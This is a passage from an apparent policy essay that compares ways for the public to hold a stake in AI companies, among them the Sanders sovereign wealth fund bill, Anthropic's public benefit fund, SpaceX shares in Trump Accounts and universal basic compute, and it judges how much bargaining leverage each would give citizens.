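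This is real control, but it would be a poor substitute for a strike. A company's board can order its data centres to shut down, but if government directors made up half the board, the other half could refuse, and managers would keep the machines running during the deadlock. The commission could therefore stop something new that needed the board's approval, such as a merger or a product launch, more easily than work already under way.

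The bill also bars the commission from voting its shares in rival companies to coordinate how they compete. A shutdown at one AI company would do the industry little harm if customers could switch to another. A fund that owned half of every large AI company could in principle shut them all down together, as a general strike once could have, but the voting ban might forbid it. The American Action Forum, in *An End to AI Competition*, doubts that the government could enforce the ban while its directors sat on every board. If the ban proved unenforceable, the public would have more leverage than the bill is meant to provide, and consumers might face higher prices.

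The text only authorises Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's value each year, minus administrative costs, although the summary says the fund will pay a yearly dividend of 5%. Congress would still have to pass a law to release the money, and it could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of cash payments. A citizen who received nothing could not sue for a share.

The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that the money for payouts would come from company dividends and acknowledged that many AI companies were not yet profitable. If the companies paid dividends worth 1% of their market value, the fund would receive only a fifth of the authorised amount.

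During a dispute, therefore, the company boards would have to declare dividends, Congress would have to release the money, and the Treasury would have to send it out. If each did so four times in five, independently of the others, *p* would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. The 50% stake would then give the public about 28 in the hypothetical country, compared with 50 if payment were certain. Even this assumes that the companies pay out everything they earn. The three decisions would probably not be independent, either. A Congress that favoured the AI companies might withhold the money and also choose commissioners who would not press for dividends.

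If Congress adopted the arrangement, it could later repeal it with an ordinary law. So far it has shown little interest in adopting it. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action after 18 June 2026, when the Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee. Roll Call judged that the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

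### Pledges by companies

Companies can also promise to share their profits without a new law. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a commitment to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits, such as those above 1% of the world's total output. A company might sign early on because it does not expect to earn that much and so expects the promise to cost it little.

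Under the Windfall Clause, a company would promise a donation by contract but would not transfer any shares, so its owners would keep all the votes. The contract would fix the size of the donation. A charity that was party to the contract could sue if the company broke its promise, but an ordinary citizen usually could not. A company that merely announced the policy, without signing a contract, could withdraw it.

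In the hypothetical country, the controllers' profits would probably be far above the threshold, so the donations would be due even during a dispute. But a court would have to enforce that obligation against companies that produce nearly everything in the country. A company whose profits stayed below the threshold would also owe nothing under the clause, however much bargaining power it had.

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. According to Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, the plan needs stockholder approval, and the fund would be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. The board could add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline that the company has not yet disclosed.

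The size of these additions depends on how Anthropic measures each rise in its value. If its value tripled, the board could add 8% with steps of half the baseline value, but only 4% if each step were half of the value at the previous step. In either case, the board could decide to add nothing.

The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to what Anthropic calls "specific populations", according to AP's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic gave AI's effects on workers as an example of what the fund might address. The company has ruled out spending the fund's shares on lobbying or political contributions, and it counts the fund as part of a larger commitment of about 20% of its shares to public purposes.

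Until the fund gives something away, however, the public owns none of it. Unlike an ordinary shareholder, a company that owns its own shares through a subsidiary has a claim only against itself. If Anthropic declared a dividend, 5% of the money would move from one part of Anthropic to another. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, told AP that the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future".

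Judging by the tax rules, the public would gain something only when Anthropic's shares go to a public charity. AP reports that Anthropic can claim a tax deduction only then, not when it puts the shares into the fund. That is also when Anthropic gives up control of them. It has no deadline for making this transfer. A private foundation must generally distribute at least 5% of its endowment each year, but an LLC has no such minimum.

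The public would not get votes from the fund either. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, stops a company from voting its own shares, including those held by a subsidiary corporation it controls. The rule keeps managers from using the company's money to stay in office. The same principle would probably apply to a wholly owned LLC, in which case nobody would vote the fund's 5%.

Anthropic's board would decide whether to add more shares. Its trustees elect four of the seven directors, and general shareholders elect the other three, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The founders have a majority of the general vote, and existing trustees choose new trustees. The blogger thezvi concludes from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Citizens have no part in these choices unless they buy shares or work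 at Anthropic. The stockholder vote on the fund may also do little to check the founders, who could approve the fund alone if the vote took place under the new share structure and needed only a simple majority.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that duty, which leaves the people who are supposed to benefit unable to enforce it themselves.

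Suppose Anthropic were one of the AI controllers and the public were in a dispute with it. Anthropic could stop the fund's payments without breaking any contract with citizens, so citizens could not rely on the fund to improve what they would receive if the two sides failed to agree.

The fund could even strengthen the company's bargaining position. Anthropic could offer grants to groups that settled and withhold them from groups that held out, which would make it harder for citizens to act together. Nothing suggests that Anthropic plans to do this, but the public would have to rely on the company's restraint, which a bargaining stake is usually meant to make unnecessary.

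If Anthropic's fund gave a million shares to an independent charity that supports people who have lost their jobs, Anthropic could not take the shares back during a dispute, and the charity could sell some of them to pay for food and rent. Anthropic has said it will publish details of the fund's governance. Rules requiring the fund to transfer shares to independent bodies every year would strengthen the public's bargaining position more than adding shares to a fund that the company controls.

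Independent ownership would still not guarantee any say in the company. According to Zinner's account of Anthropic's final prospectus, Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, but their Class N shares carry no vote on general matters. Several of Anthropic's shareholders have other leverage because they sell it chips or computing capacity, and some have contracts that set conditions on its financing. A public fund with the same non-voting shares would have no comparable leverage.

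The table compares the arrangements, leaving out OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund because so many of its terms are undecided.

| Arrangement | Who owns the asset | Who votes the shares | Who decides the payout | Who can revoke it | What citizens receive in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend paid from taxes | Companies' existing owners | Companies' existing owners | Legislature | Legislature | Payments, if companies pay the tax and the legislature passes it on |
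| American Equity Fund | The fund, then citizens | Citizens, once they receive shares | Legislature | Legislature, unless the constitution protects the tax | Income from shares they already own |
| 5% of OpenAI | Probably a federal department | Probably the executive branch | Congress | Government | Whatever Congress spends on them |
| Sanders bill | Treasury trust fund | Seven commissioners | Congress | Congress | Company dividends, if Congress releases them |
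| Windfall Clause | Companies' existing owners | Companies' existing owners | The contract | The company, unless someone can sue | Donations, if profits pass the threshold and courts can enforce the contract |
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic | Probably nobody | Anthropic | Anthropic, unless it binds itself | Past grants, plus any that Anthropic continues |

### The government as owner and regulator

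A government fund prevents a company from controlling the public's stake in itself, but it creates a different conflict of interest. Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, argue that a government that profits from AI companies will regulate them less. For example, a rule that delays a new model might protect the public but reduce the value of the government's shares. Abdullahi raises the same concern about the talks on giving the government 5% of OpenAI.

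The objection has some force, but the government already profits from these companies. The US federal tax on corporate profits is 21%, so the Treasury gets roughly 21 cents of each extra dollar a company earns. If the company paid out all its after-tax profits, a 5% stake would give the Treasury about 4 cents more. The 50% stake in the Sanders bill would give it about 39 cents more, for a total of about 60 cents including the tax.

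| Federal stake | Treasury's loss from a safety rule that costs companies $10 billion in profits |
|---|---|
| None | $2.1 billion |
| 5% | $2.5 billion |
| 50% | $6.05 billion |

On these figures, a 5% stake barely changes the government's financial interest, while a 50% stake nearly triples it. Some of that extra caution might be reasonable, because a government that bears more of a rule's cost has more reason to check that the rule is worth it. The danger is that the cost would appear in the budget every year, while the harm the rule prevented might be hard to measure.

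A stake can also distort policy in a way that a general tax does not. If the government owned part of OpenAI but none of its competitors, it would gain from rules that favored OpenAI over them. The Sanders bill reduces this problem because it covers every large AI company. However, the government would still have a reason to protect those companies from smaller ones below the $200 million threshold. Citizens might also be less willing to support strict rules if their yearly payment depended on the companies' success.

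The bill includes some safeguards. The fund could not bail out a failing AI company, and the commission's goals do not include making a profit beyond what solvency requires. But Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's market value each year, so it would have less to spend if AI share prices fell. The commissioners might accept lower profits even if the members of Congress who released the money were unwilling to.

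In August 2025, for example, the US government agreed to buy just under 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using subsidies it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. As part of the deal, the government gave up its rights to reclaim an earlier grant and to share in Intel's profits under it. It also dropped project milestones that Intel had been required to meet.

The Intel deal partly supports the objection. The government gave up conditions it could have enforced and received shares that lose value if Intel does badly. But the conditions came with a subsidy and were not safety rules, and Intel is mainly a chip manufacturer. The deal does not show that regulators have treated Intel more gently because the government owns part of it, nor does it show how a government would act if an AI company's product were dangerous but highly profitable.

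Supporters of public stakes can reply that shareholder votes give the government another means of control. A government director could learn about a risky model during development, whereas a regulator might hear of it only when the company was ready to release it. The director could also oppose a decision that no law prohibited. This is one of the main arguments for the Sanders bill, and it is a good one where regulators have little information or authority.

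The U.S. government's stake in Intel gave it a financial interest in the company but little formal control, because it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The government had other ways to influence Intel that did not depend on owning shares. About two weeks before the deal, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign.

The reply is more convincing for the Sanders bill, which would give the government half the votes and seats on the board while leaving its power to regulate intact. A commissioner could vote against a dangerous project, and a regulator could still ban it. But votes can only affect companies in which the government owns shares, while a law can apply to every company. The same President and Senate would also choose the commissioners and the heads of most federal regulators, so one election could weaken both forms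 of control.

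## Shares held by citizens in their own names

Members of President Trump's cabinet have disagreed about who should hold any shares that AI companies give up. According to Semafor's *SpaceX, US government discuss stock donation for Trump Accounts*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in personal investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. In an opinion piece for The Information, Scott Stanford complains that most proposals leave the shares with the government and never explain how a citizen would hold one.

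Under the Sanders bill, Congress would have to release the money and a commission would vote the shares. Personal ownership would remove both obstacles. But shares would still pass through intermediaries between the company and the citizen, and several of them can block the owner.

### How a SpaceX share reaches a child

The Trump Account, a retirement account for children that Congress created in 2025, is the closest thing the United States has to universal basic capital. The government contributes $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 through 2028. On 1 October 2026, the Treasury automatically opened accounts for children who did not have one, and there are now nearly 70 million accounts.

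Money in the accounts normally goes into index funds. Fortune (2026) reported that all deposits would go into a State Street fund that follows the S&P 500. The child owns units of the fund, the fund owns the company shares, and its manager votes them.

In September 2026, temporary Treasury rules also opened the accounts to donated company shares. On 25 November, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and the developer of the Grok AI models, promised one new share to every "currently active" account. *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'* (Lin, 2026) reports that Musk will add one of his own, making the gift worth about $255 per child. Musk said the company's shares would arrive in December and his in June 2027.

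| Stage | Who decides | What could block the child |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | SpaceX | It changes or cancels the gift before delivery |
| Transfer | Treasury | It rejects the donation or approves a narrower group of children |
| Custody | Account trustee | It freezes the account or makes an error in its records |
| Management | Parent or guardian | Nobody claims the account |
| Voting | Guardian or trustee | Nobody votes, or the founder outvotes everyone |
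| Sale | Treasury, through its rules | The child must wait up to five years |
| Dividends | SpaceX's board | It declares none |
| Withdrawal | Congress, through tax law | The child gets no cash before adulthood |

SpaceX described the gift as a forward-looking statement and said it might need approval from the government or others, according to IBTimes UK's *Not Every US Child Qualifies for Elon Musk's SpaceX Shares*. Under the rules summarised in Mondaq's *Treasury Issues Temporary Regulations On Trump Accounts And Contributions*, the donor must be a government or a charity, so SpaceX can't give the shares directly to children and would presumably have to go through a charity. The donor and the Treasury must then agree on which children qualify and on what date.

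SpaceX has not said whether "currently active" includes accounts that no parent has claimed, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Free SpaceX Shares*. The answer could determine who gets most of the shares, since families claimed fewer than 1% of the 60 million automatic accounts in the first week (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Trump Says Musk Is Giving SpaceX Stock To Millions Of Kids*). An unclaimed account can receive donated shares, but no adult has the authority to manage it.

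The child's name will probably not appear in SpaceX's register. A nominee called Cede & Co. is the registered owner of most publicly traded American shares, and banks and brokers record which customers the shares really belong to. This system works well for ordinary investors, but in a political dispute a government could order a few financial firms to freeze every child's account at once, whereas to break a general strike it would have to get millions of people back to work.

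It is unclear who would vote the donated shares. According to the IRS, the adult responsible for an account can choose among the approved investments, move the account to another provider and name a successor. Those powers do not obviously include the right to vote the shares.

The children's shares would carry little voting power at SpaceX. They would be Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. Lin gives totals of 8.25 billion Class A shares and 5.33 billion Class B shares, which makes about 61.6 billion votes. Two shares for each of 70 million children would carry 140 million votes, or 0.23% of the total. Musk controls about 82% of the votes, so he would win even if every other shareholder voted with the children.

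Musk has also promised every child another share each year, but the children would never have as much as 1% of the votes if the shares are sold on schedule. Donated shares must stay in an account for five years or until the end of the year in which the child turns 17, whichever comes first. The trustee is then supposed to sell them within a reasonable time, according to the article *SpaceX-Aktie für jedes US-Kind*.

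Families cannot refuse the shares, and they cannot sell them early even if the company is in trouble. Financial Express' *Trump Accounts explained* lists certain takeovers and tender offers among the exceptions to the holding rule. If a trustee sells too soon, it must buy back the same number of shares. A lawyer quoted in CNBC's *If Elon Musk gifts SpaceX stock through Trump Accounts* warns that the child would bear the cost if the price had risen in the meantime. A court might decide that the holding rule conflicts with the law behind the accounts, which generally requires index funds. Even without a lawsuit, the temporary rules expire in September 2029, more than two years before the five-year holding period would end for a share donated in December 2026.

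The dividends would not help a family during a dispute either. CBS News' *How Trump accounts for kids will work and more key details* explains that families cannot withdraw money before the child turns 18, except in a few narrow cases such as the child's death. A child who turned five in 2026 would have to wait until 2039. Even then, the ordinary rules for retirement accounts would apply, and early withdrawals would usually incur income tax and a 10% penalty. So even if the enforcement probability *p* were 1, the gift would add nothing to a young child's disagreement payoff for years.

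This is a reasonable way to build savings, as Congress intended the accounts to do, but a poor way to support families while they hold out for a better deal.

### Innovation Accounts

*Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (Cannon, 2026) proposes similar accounts for adults. The government or private donors would put $1,000 or $5,000 per person into an index of technology shares. A private company would manage the investments under government oversight, and holders could cash out their gains at set intervals, perhaps every couple of years. The law behind Trump Accounts excludes single-industry indexes, according to the Federal Register notice on the accounts' investments, so the proposal would need new legislation if it used public money in that system.

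Adults could spend this money during a dispute, which makes the accounts more useful for bargaining than a child's locked shares. But holders could withdraw only their gains. If a $5,000 account had grown to $6,000, its owner could take out $1,000. If a dispute with the AI companies then cut technology share prices by 20%, the account would be worth $4,800 and the owner could take out nothing. Withdrawals would be most likely to stop when people needed the money to hold out. The owners would probably have no votes either, because the manager would hold the shares.

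Cannon estimates that $1,000 for every adult would cost about $270 billion. One cheaper version would cover only workers in industries where unemployment had reached 1.5 times its ten-year average. The money would then go to people AI had harmed, but many would get it after losing the job they might have bargained over.

### Whether a stake is harder to withdraw than a transfer

*Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), an essay by RadicalxChange, a group that promotes new forms of property and democracy, argues that ownership is more secure than a cash transfer. It says that a basic income paid from AI profits lasts only while it is politically convenient, whereas a stake "can't easily be pulled out from under" its owners.

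American law gives this argument some support. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation if it takes people's shares, but Congress can cut future Social Security pensions with an ordinary law, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right in them. Still, Social Security has paid monthly pensions since 1940, so a transfer that enough voters support can last a long time.

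Unlike the Sanders bill, personal ownership would let citizens sue over missing payments. If the trustee of a Trump Account paid a child's dividend to someone else, a guardian could identify the account and the missing sum. The law also defines the account as being for the child's "exclusive benefit", according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Implementing Trump Account Eligible Investments*.

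Suing the company's directors would be harder. Shareholders can sometimes sue directors on a company's behalf, for example over an excessive payment to its founder. But Texas, SpaceX's legal home, lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding for bringing such a suit, as high as 3% of its shares. If SpaceX set the minimum at 3%, all 70 million children together would fall short, because with two shares each they would own only about 1%.

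RadicalxChange's argument is about keeping the asset, but in a dispute the income matters more. Suppose the public in the hypothetical country owns 5% of the AI companies through personal shares. The courts are 95% likely to protect its ownership, but the boards are only 20% likely to keep paying dividends. The enforcement probability is then 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, and the public gets about 5.9. A 5% tax-funded payment with a 50% chance of surviving the dispute would give it about 7.3, although the legislature could abolish the payment much more easily than it could take the shares.

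The shares would have an advantage after the dispute because the boards could resume dividends themselves, while restoring an abolished payment would require a new law. RadicalxChange is therefore probably right about the long run, at least in a country with independent courts.

Individual ownership fits the essay's argument best, but the essay opposes it because it expects a few buyers to collect the shares. It prefers a collective body that cannot easily sell them. However, a legislature could redirect a public body's income as easily as it could redirect a tax-funded dividend.

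Under data equity, one of its two schemes, writers, artists and others whose work trains an AI model would still receive their own equity in that model. The mixture of data used in training would help determine each group's share, and the measured relationship between data and performance would help determine how much to pay in total. The idea comes from an internal Anthropic memo of 2021 that became public in a lawsuit, and RadicalxChange says no AI company has put it into practice.

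RadicalxChange also wants an exemption from antitrust law so that creators can negotiate together, with binding arbitration if talks fail. Arbitration might strengthen their bargaining position more than equity would, because creators who refused a bad offer could expect an award instead of nothing. But companies already hold much of the material, so they may lose little if creators refuse to license it again. Equity in one model could also lose most of its value when the company released a better one, unless the contract covered later models.

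The other scheme, partial common ownership, gives individuals no shares. An AI company would name a price for its most capable model, pay a regular fee based on that price and have to sell the model at that price on demand. Suppose the fee is 5% a year and the model is worth $100 billion to the company. Naming $40 billion would cut the annual fee from $5 billion to $2 billion, but the company could then have to sell the model for $60 billion less than it is worth to the company. Taiwan used a similar system for land from 1954 to 1977, with the government as the only possible buyer.

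If the government had the money, partial common ownership would let the public threaten to buy the model, which ordinary shareholders cannot do. Unlike a seller of land, however, a company that sold its model might secretly keep a copy. RadicalxChange also warns that the highest bidder may be the one who would exploit the model most aggressively for revenue. It suggests that a public trust keep the model and license it only to approved operators, but the public would then depend on the trust.

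### Selling the shares

Suppose every citizen owns a share worth $1,000, and one citizen needs the money for a car repair. Selling makes sense, because a single vote would not decide anything. But a buyer who collects ten million of these votes might gain control of the company. Each seller would receive a fair price for the share but no compensation for the public's loss of power. Freely saleable shares can end up with a few owners this way, as happened in Russia in the 1990s.

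A ban on sales prevents this but can leave people with an asset they cannot use. If a company suspended dividends for two years, a family with a locked share would get nothing from it during that time. If sales were allowed, the family could sell a share that normally paid $50 a year for roughly $900, as long as investors expected dividends to resume. Selling part of a larger holding each month could support people during a dispute, while selling everything at once would only give them a way to exit.

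However, the price would be much lower if millions of people sold at once or if investors doubted that dividends would ever resume. The AI controllers might be the only buyers with enough money.

The holding period for donated shares in Trump Accounts benefits donors as well as children. Jane Ditelberg, a tax strategist quoted by CNBC, says it virtually eliminates the risk that recipients will sell in large numbers and depress the share price. Such selling was also one of the few ways families could have put pressure on SpaceX. The pressure would have been weak, since 140 million shares are less than 2% of the company's Class A shares and the families would have lost money too.

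A limit on how many shares one buyer can own seems better than a ban on sales, because it targets concentrated ownership directly. Rich buyers could try to evade the limit through relatives and shell companies, so someone would have to check who really owned the shares. A public fund could instead promise to buy shares back at the market price, but it might run out of cash in a dispute, when the most people would want to sell. Corporations owned by Alaska Natives have generally relied on restricting sales.

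### Getting millions of shareholders to act together

Even with ordinary voting shares, a large public holding may have little influence. Suppose citizens own 30% of an AI company but vote only a quarter of their shares, and those votes split 60 to 40 in favour of stopping a dangerous project. That is 4.5% of the company's votes for stopping it and 3% against, a lead of only 1.5 points. A founder with 20% of the votes who wanted the project to continue could easily outvote them.

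Citizens who hold shares in their own names have little reason to read a company's proposals and vote, because doing so takes time and each person's vote is almost certain to make no difference. Strikes have a similar problem, but strikers know one another, can see who has stayed at work and usually have a union. Shareholders scattered across a country have none of these advantages, so the company might not take their threat to replace its directors seriously.

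In a proxy pool, citizens keep their shares but authorise an organisation to vote on their behalf until they withdraw permission. If the pool in this example voted the full 30% as a majority of its members wanted, it would beat the founder's 20% unless most other shareholders sided with him. Pools are cheap and easy to leave, which also makes them easy to break up. A company could offer members a discount or a small payment to withdraw, and each could accept while hoping that the others stayed. Companies can organise pools too. In 2025, ExxonMobil introduced a standing instruction that lets small shareholders vote with its board every year.

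A voting trust binds its members more firmly because they transfer their shares to trustees for a fixed period, while keeping the right to the income. The company cannot win the members over one at a time, so a threat from the trustees is more credible. But the company could try to win over the trustees instead, and they might betray the members or make bad decisions before the period ended.

Citizens could also elect the people who vote their shares. ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth* describes a plan for rideshare drivers who lose work to driverless cars. Operating permits would require the car operators to contribute part of their fares to a trust governed by drivers. The trust would provide current income, shares in the platforms and diversified investment accounts. Delilah Rothenberg, who proposed the plan, argues that basic income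 and central funds leave most people dependent on modest payments decided by others.

Drivers in one city have more in common than the citizens of a whole country, so they would probably find it easier to agree on instructions for their trust. Operators would also have to pay part of the drivers' income as a condition of their permits. If an operator stopped paying, the city could threaten to take that operator's cars off the road, which would harm it far more than losing a shareholder vote.

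For a national stake, elected delegates with fixed terms seem the most promising remedy. They could make threats that individual members could not undo during a dispute, and members could replace the delegates afterwards. But their elections might attract few voters, and AI companies could spend heavily on their preferred candidates. The delegates would resemble the commissioners in the Sanders bill, except that citizens would choose them directly.

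## Claims on computing power and the power to switch it off

Citizens who own AI shares depend on company boards to declare dividends, even if elected delegates vote the shares for them. A claim on computing power would remove that dependence by giving citizens the use of the machines instead of part of the profits. But citizens would then depend on whoever houses, powers and programs the machines.

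### Universal basic compute

On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Sam Altman wondered whether the future might look more like "Universal Basic Compute" than universal basic income. Everyone would get a "slice of GPT-7's compute", meaning part of the capacity behind a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes the passage, and TechSpot noted that he gave no further detail.

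He returned to the subject in July 2025, when the comedian Theo Von asked him in an interview how people would survive if AI took their jobs (Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as ‘this weird emergent thing’*). According to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, Altman floated the "crazy idea" of dividing part of the world's AI capacity equally among everyone on Earth. People could use, sell or pool their shares. He measured these in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* quotes him as suggesting "one trillion tokens" for everybody.

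A promise of tokens has no definite value until someone fixes the price and the model. At $1 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would cost $1 million, and providing that many to each of eight billion people would cost about 70 times the world's yearly output. Altman presumably meant his figure as an illustration.

Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* reports that by May 2026 Altman favoured universal basic compute over a fixed cash payment. He later called more loosely for "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as quoted in Weeks' *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*. None of these remarks specifies who would issue the claims, which machines would back them or what would happen if a provider refused to deliver. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes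 state-issued permits for compute and robots in its survey of policies, so economists have at least begun to treat the idea as a policy option.

Altman's version lets people sell their share of computing power. Growiec and colleagues warn that universal basic capital would stop reducing inequality if people could transfer or accumulate it, and a permanent claim on computing power would have the same problem. Selling one month's computing time is safer, because the seller gets a new allotment the following month.

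### Four kinds of compute claim

A compute claim might be credits with a provider, a tradable right to capacity, legal title to particular chips, or a machine in the holder's own home. These forms differ most in what the holder still has if the data centre operator refuses to cooperate.

| Claim | What the holder needs from others | What remains if the operator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Credits with a provider | The provider's model, machines and price list | A lawsuit |
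| Tradable right to capacity | An operator, a model and, to earn money, a buyer | The right to use another operator, if one will accept it |
| Title to particular chips | A building, electricity, a network, repairs and a model | The chips, once the owner can collect them and house them elsewhere |
| Physical possession | Electricity, spare parts and a model, plus a network and a buyer to earn money | A working machine and any model already stored on it |

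**Credits** are the easiest claim to hand out, because a company only has to add a number to each person's account. The company also decides what that number buys. In Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman expects every model provider's business to look like selling tokens, which may come from bigger or smaller models at different prices. A provider that owed each citizen a fixed number of tokens could therefore save money by using a smaller model. Weeks objects that private schemes of this kind risk replacing democratic citizenship with dependence on a company.

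A public provider would reduce that dependence. The European Union pools publicly owned supercomputers through EuroHPC, and the United States has the National AI Research Resource. Both serve selected users, and in the American case administrators decide who is eligible and how much they get, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that public computing cooperatives shift control over access from investors to the people who write the allocation rules. In the hypothetical country, where a ministry is one of the AI controllers, a public provider would protect citizens from the companies but not from the ministry.

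Suppose each citizen had a tradable right to 100 hours a month on a standard chip at any licensed data centre. If one operator refused, the citizen could go to another, or sell the hours to someone who had found a willing operator. This works only if an hour in one data centre is a fair substitute for an hour in another. German technologists and financiers launched the Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange in 2014 to trade spare computing power, but it closed in 2016, partly because they found computing power too hard to standardise, according to Hindustan Times' *How to turn compute into a financial asset*.

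Two startups have since joined with large American exchanges to launch contracts on the future price of AI chip rental. Each publishes its own index of the hourly price of renting Nvidia's H100 chip. The gap between the two indexes was about 10% in mid-2026, down from 40% two months earlier. Some people in the industry think a well-functioning market could be a decade away. Even a good market would protect citizens only if a single operator refused to deliver. If all the operators refused at once, the value of the rights would depend on what a court could enforce.

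Legal title to machines may be of little use without possession, as a dispute between two cryptocurrency companies shows. Celsius, a lender, owned more than 37,000 Bitcoin-mining machines and kept them in buildings run by Core Scientific. According to a report posted by the American Bankruptcy Institute, Celsius complained that Core had installed machines late and supplied them with too little power. Core complained of $7.8 million in unpaid power bills. By the end of 2022 both companies were bankrupt. They then agreed that Core would switch the machines off, according to The Block's *Core Scientific will cut power to 37,000 Celsius miners* (2023).

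Bankruptcy law normally freezes attempts to seize a bankrupt company's property, but the judge found that Core could seek to end the hosting contracts without violating that freeze (Unchained). Celsius kept its machines and had to remove them at its own expense within about ten weeks, according to Blockworks' *Core Scientific To Switch Off Celsius’ Miners, Freeing Space for Other Clients*. Ethan Vera, an executive at the mining company Luxor, expected the outcome to help Core against other customers, who he said would be less inclined to sue if Core could turn off their machines during a lawsuit (CoinGeek).

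Core had a real grievance, and a host that cut off customers who paid their bills would have a weaker legal case. But a host can raise its charges until customers cannot pay. Citizens who owned chips in the AI controllers' data centres could face the same pressure, and millions of them would find it harder than Celsius did to arrange transport and another site.

**Possession.** A machine at home is much harder to cut off, but it earns little. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes networks that pay people to run AI jobs on their own graphics cards. One of them, Salad, charges customers from $0.02 an hour. At that price, a card that worked all month would bring in about $14 before Salad took its share, while a powerful gaming card would use $40 to $50 of electricity. Powerful cards may rent for more than the minimum price, but their owners still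 depend on the platform for work. In 2021, when Salad used its members' cards to mine cryptocurrency, the members received roughly 14 cents of each dollar the network made.

Two newer networks plan to run only smaller open models, which anyone can download, because home machines cannot handle the largest ones. The networks would still depend on someone else to supply the models, a weakness that *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* identifies in local computing generally. A household could keep using a downloaded model throughout a dispute, but it might wait a long time for a better one.

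Hosting a machine on one's own land does not guarantee control over it either. The American company SPAN plans to install cabinets of eight AI chips at people's houses and pay the owners a monthly sum for hosting them, according to SlashGear's *This Company Wants To Pay Your Power Bill*. SPAN's software would run all the cabinets as one cloud service, and the homeowners would have no say in what the machines did.

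### When computing power is better than cash

Trammell and Ho compare the choice between giving people capital and cash to that between food stamps and cash. In normal times, cash is at least as useful as computing time with the same market price, because the recipient can spend it on computing time or on rent. A commenter on Slashdot's article pointed out that a chatbot supplier has an obvious interest in people receiving computing time instead of cash, much as farmers' lobbies like welfare programmes that distribute food.

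A dispute can reverse the comparison. Suppose a town cooperative owns computers that do its members' bookkeeping, tutor their children and give basic medical advice. The members would otherwise pay 20 a month for these services, and electricity and repairs cost 5, so the computers are worth 15 a month to them. A cash dividend of 15 a month would be worth the same until the AI controllers doubled the price of their services. The cash would then buy half as much, while the cooperative's computers would do the same work. If the controllers refused to sell to the town, cash could not replace the computers.

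This advantage depends on whether the members can use what the computers produce. Bookkeeping would not feed them, and if they tried to sell it, the largest buyers might be the companies they were in dispute with. Growiec and colleagues model physical capital and thinking, whether by people or AI, as complements, so neither can make up for a severe shortage of the other. A town with plenty of AI advice but no farm machinery would still go hungry. Computing power raises the public's disagreement payoff most when people also have land, energy and robots, or when the controllers' main threat is to withhold services that a computer can provide.

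Cash is better than a claim on computing power when the provider controls what the claim will buy. Suppose a citizen receives 1,000 credits a month and a tax return costs ten. During a dispute, the provider raises the price to 40. The provider has kept its promise to supply 1,000 credits, but they now buy 25 tax returns instead of 100. Inflation can also reduce what a dollar payment buys, but a single AI company cannot quadruple every price in the economy. The provider could also replace the model, and a business that relied on the old one might have to start again.

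Owners of chips face the risk that newer hardware will make theirs obsolete, though this has happened more slowly than some people expected. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in March 2025 that nobody would want the company's Hopper chips, which include the H100, once it was shipping the next generation in volume. According to Hindustan Times, Hopper chips have kept much of their rental value. Westenberg reports in *Is Compute the New Oil?* that Amazon raised its price for an hour on an H100 from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October, an increase of 15% for a chip that first shipped in 2022. But the reason is a shortage of computing power, and a claim that depends on that shortage for its value could lose it quickly once companies have built enough.

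### A fixed allocation in a growing economy

A claim can also become less important while every machine keeps working. Suppose the hypothetical country has 1,000 units of computing capacity, which produce the controllers' 90 a year, and the public has a reliable right to 10 of those units. The public holds 1% of capacity, which earns 0.9 a year. If the controllers then expand total capacity to 10,000 units, the public still has its 10 units, but they are only 0.1% of the total.

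The public's loss from this depends on how much the new machines add to output. If output also grows tenfold, each unit earns as much as before. If a shortage of energy or land lets output only double, each unit earns a fifth as much.

| | Before | Output grows tenfold | Output doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 90 | 900 | 180 |
| Income from 10 units | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Income from 1% of capacity | 0.9 | 9 | 1.8 |

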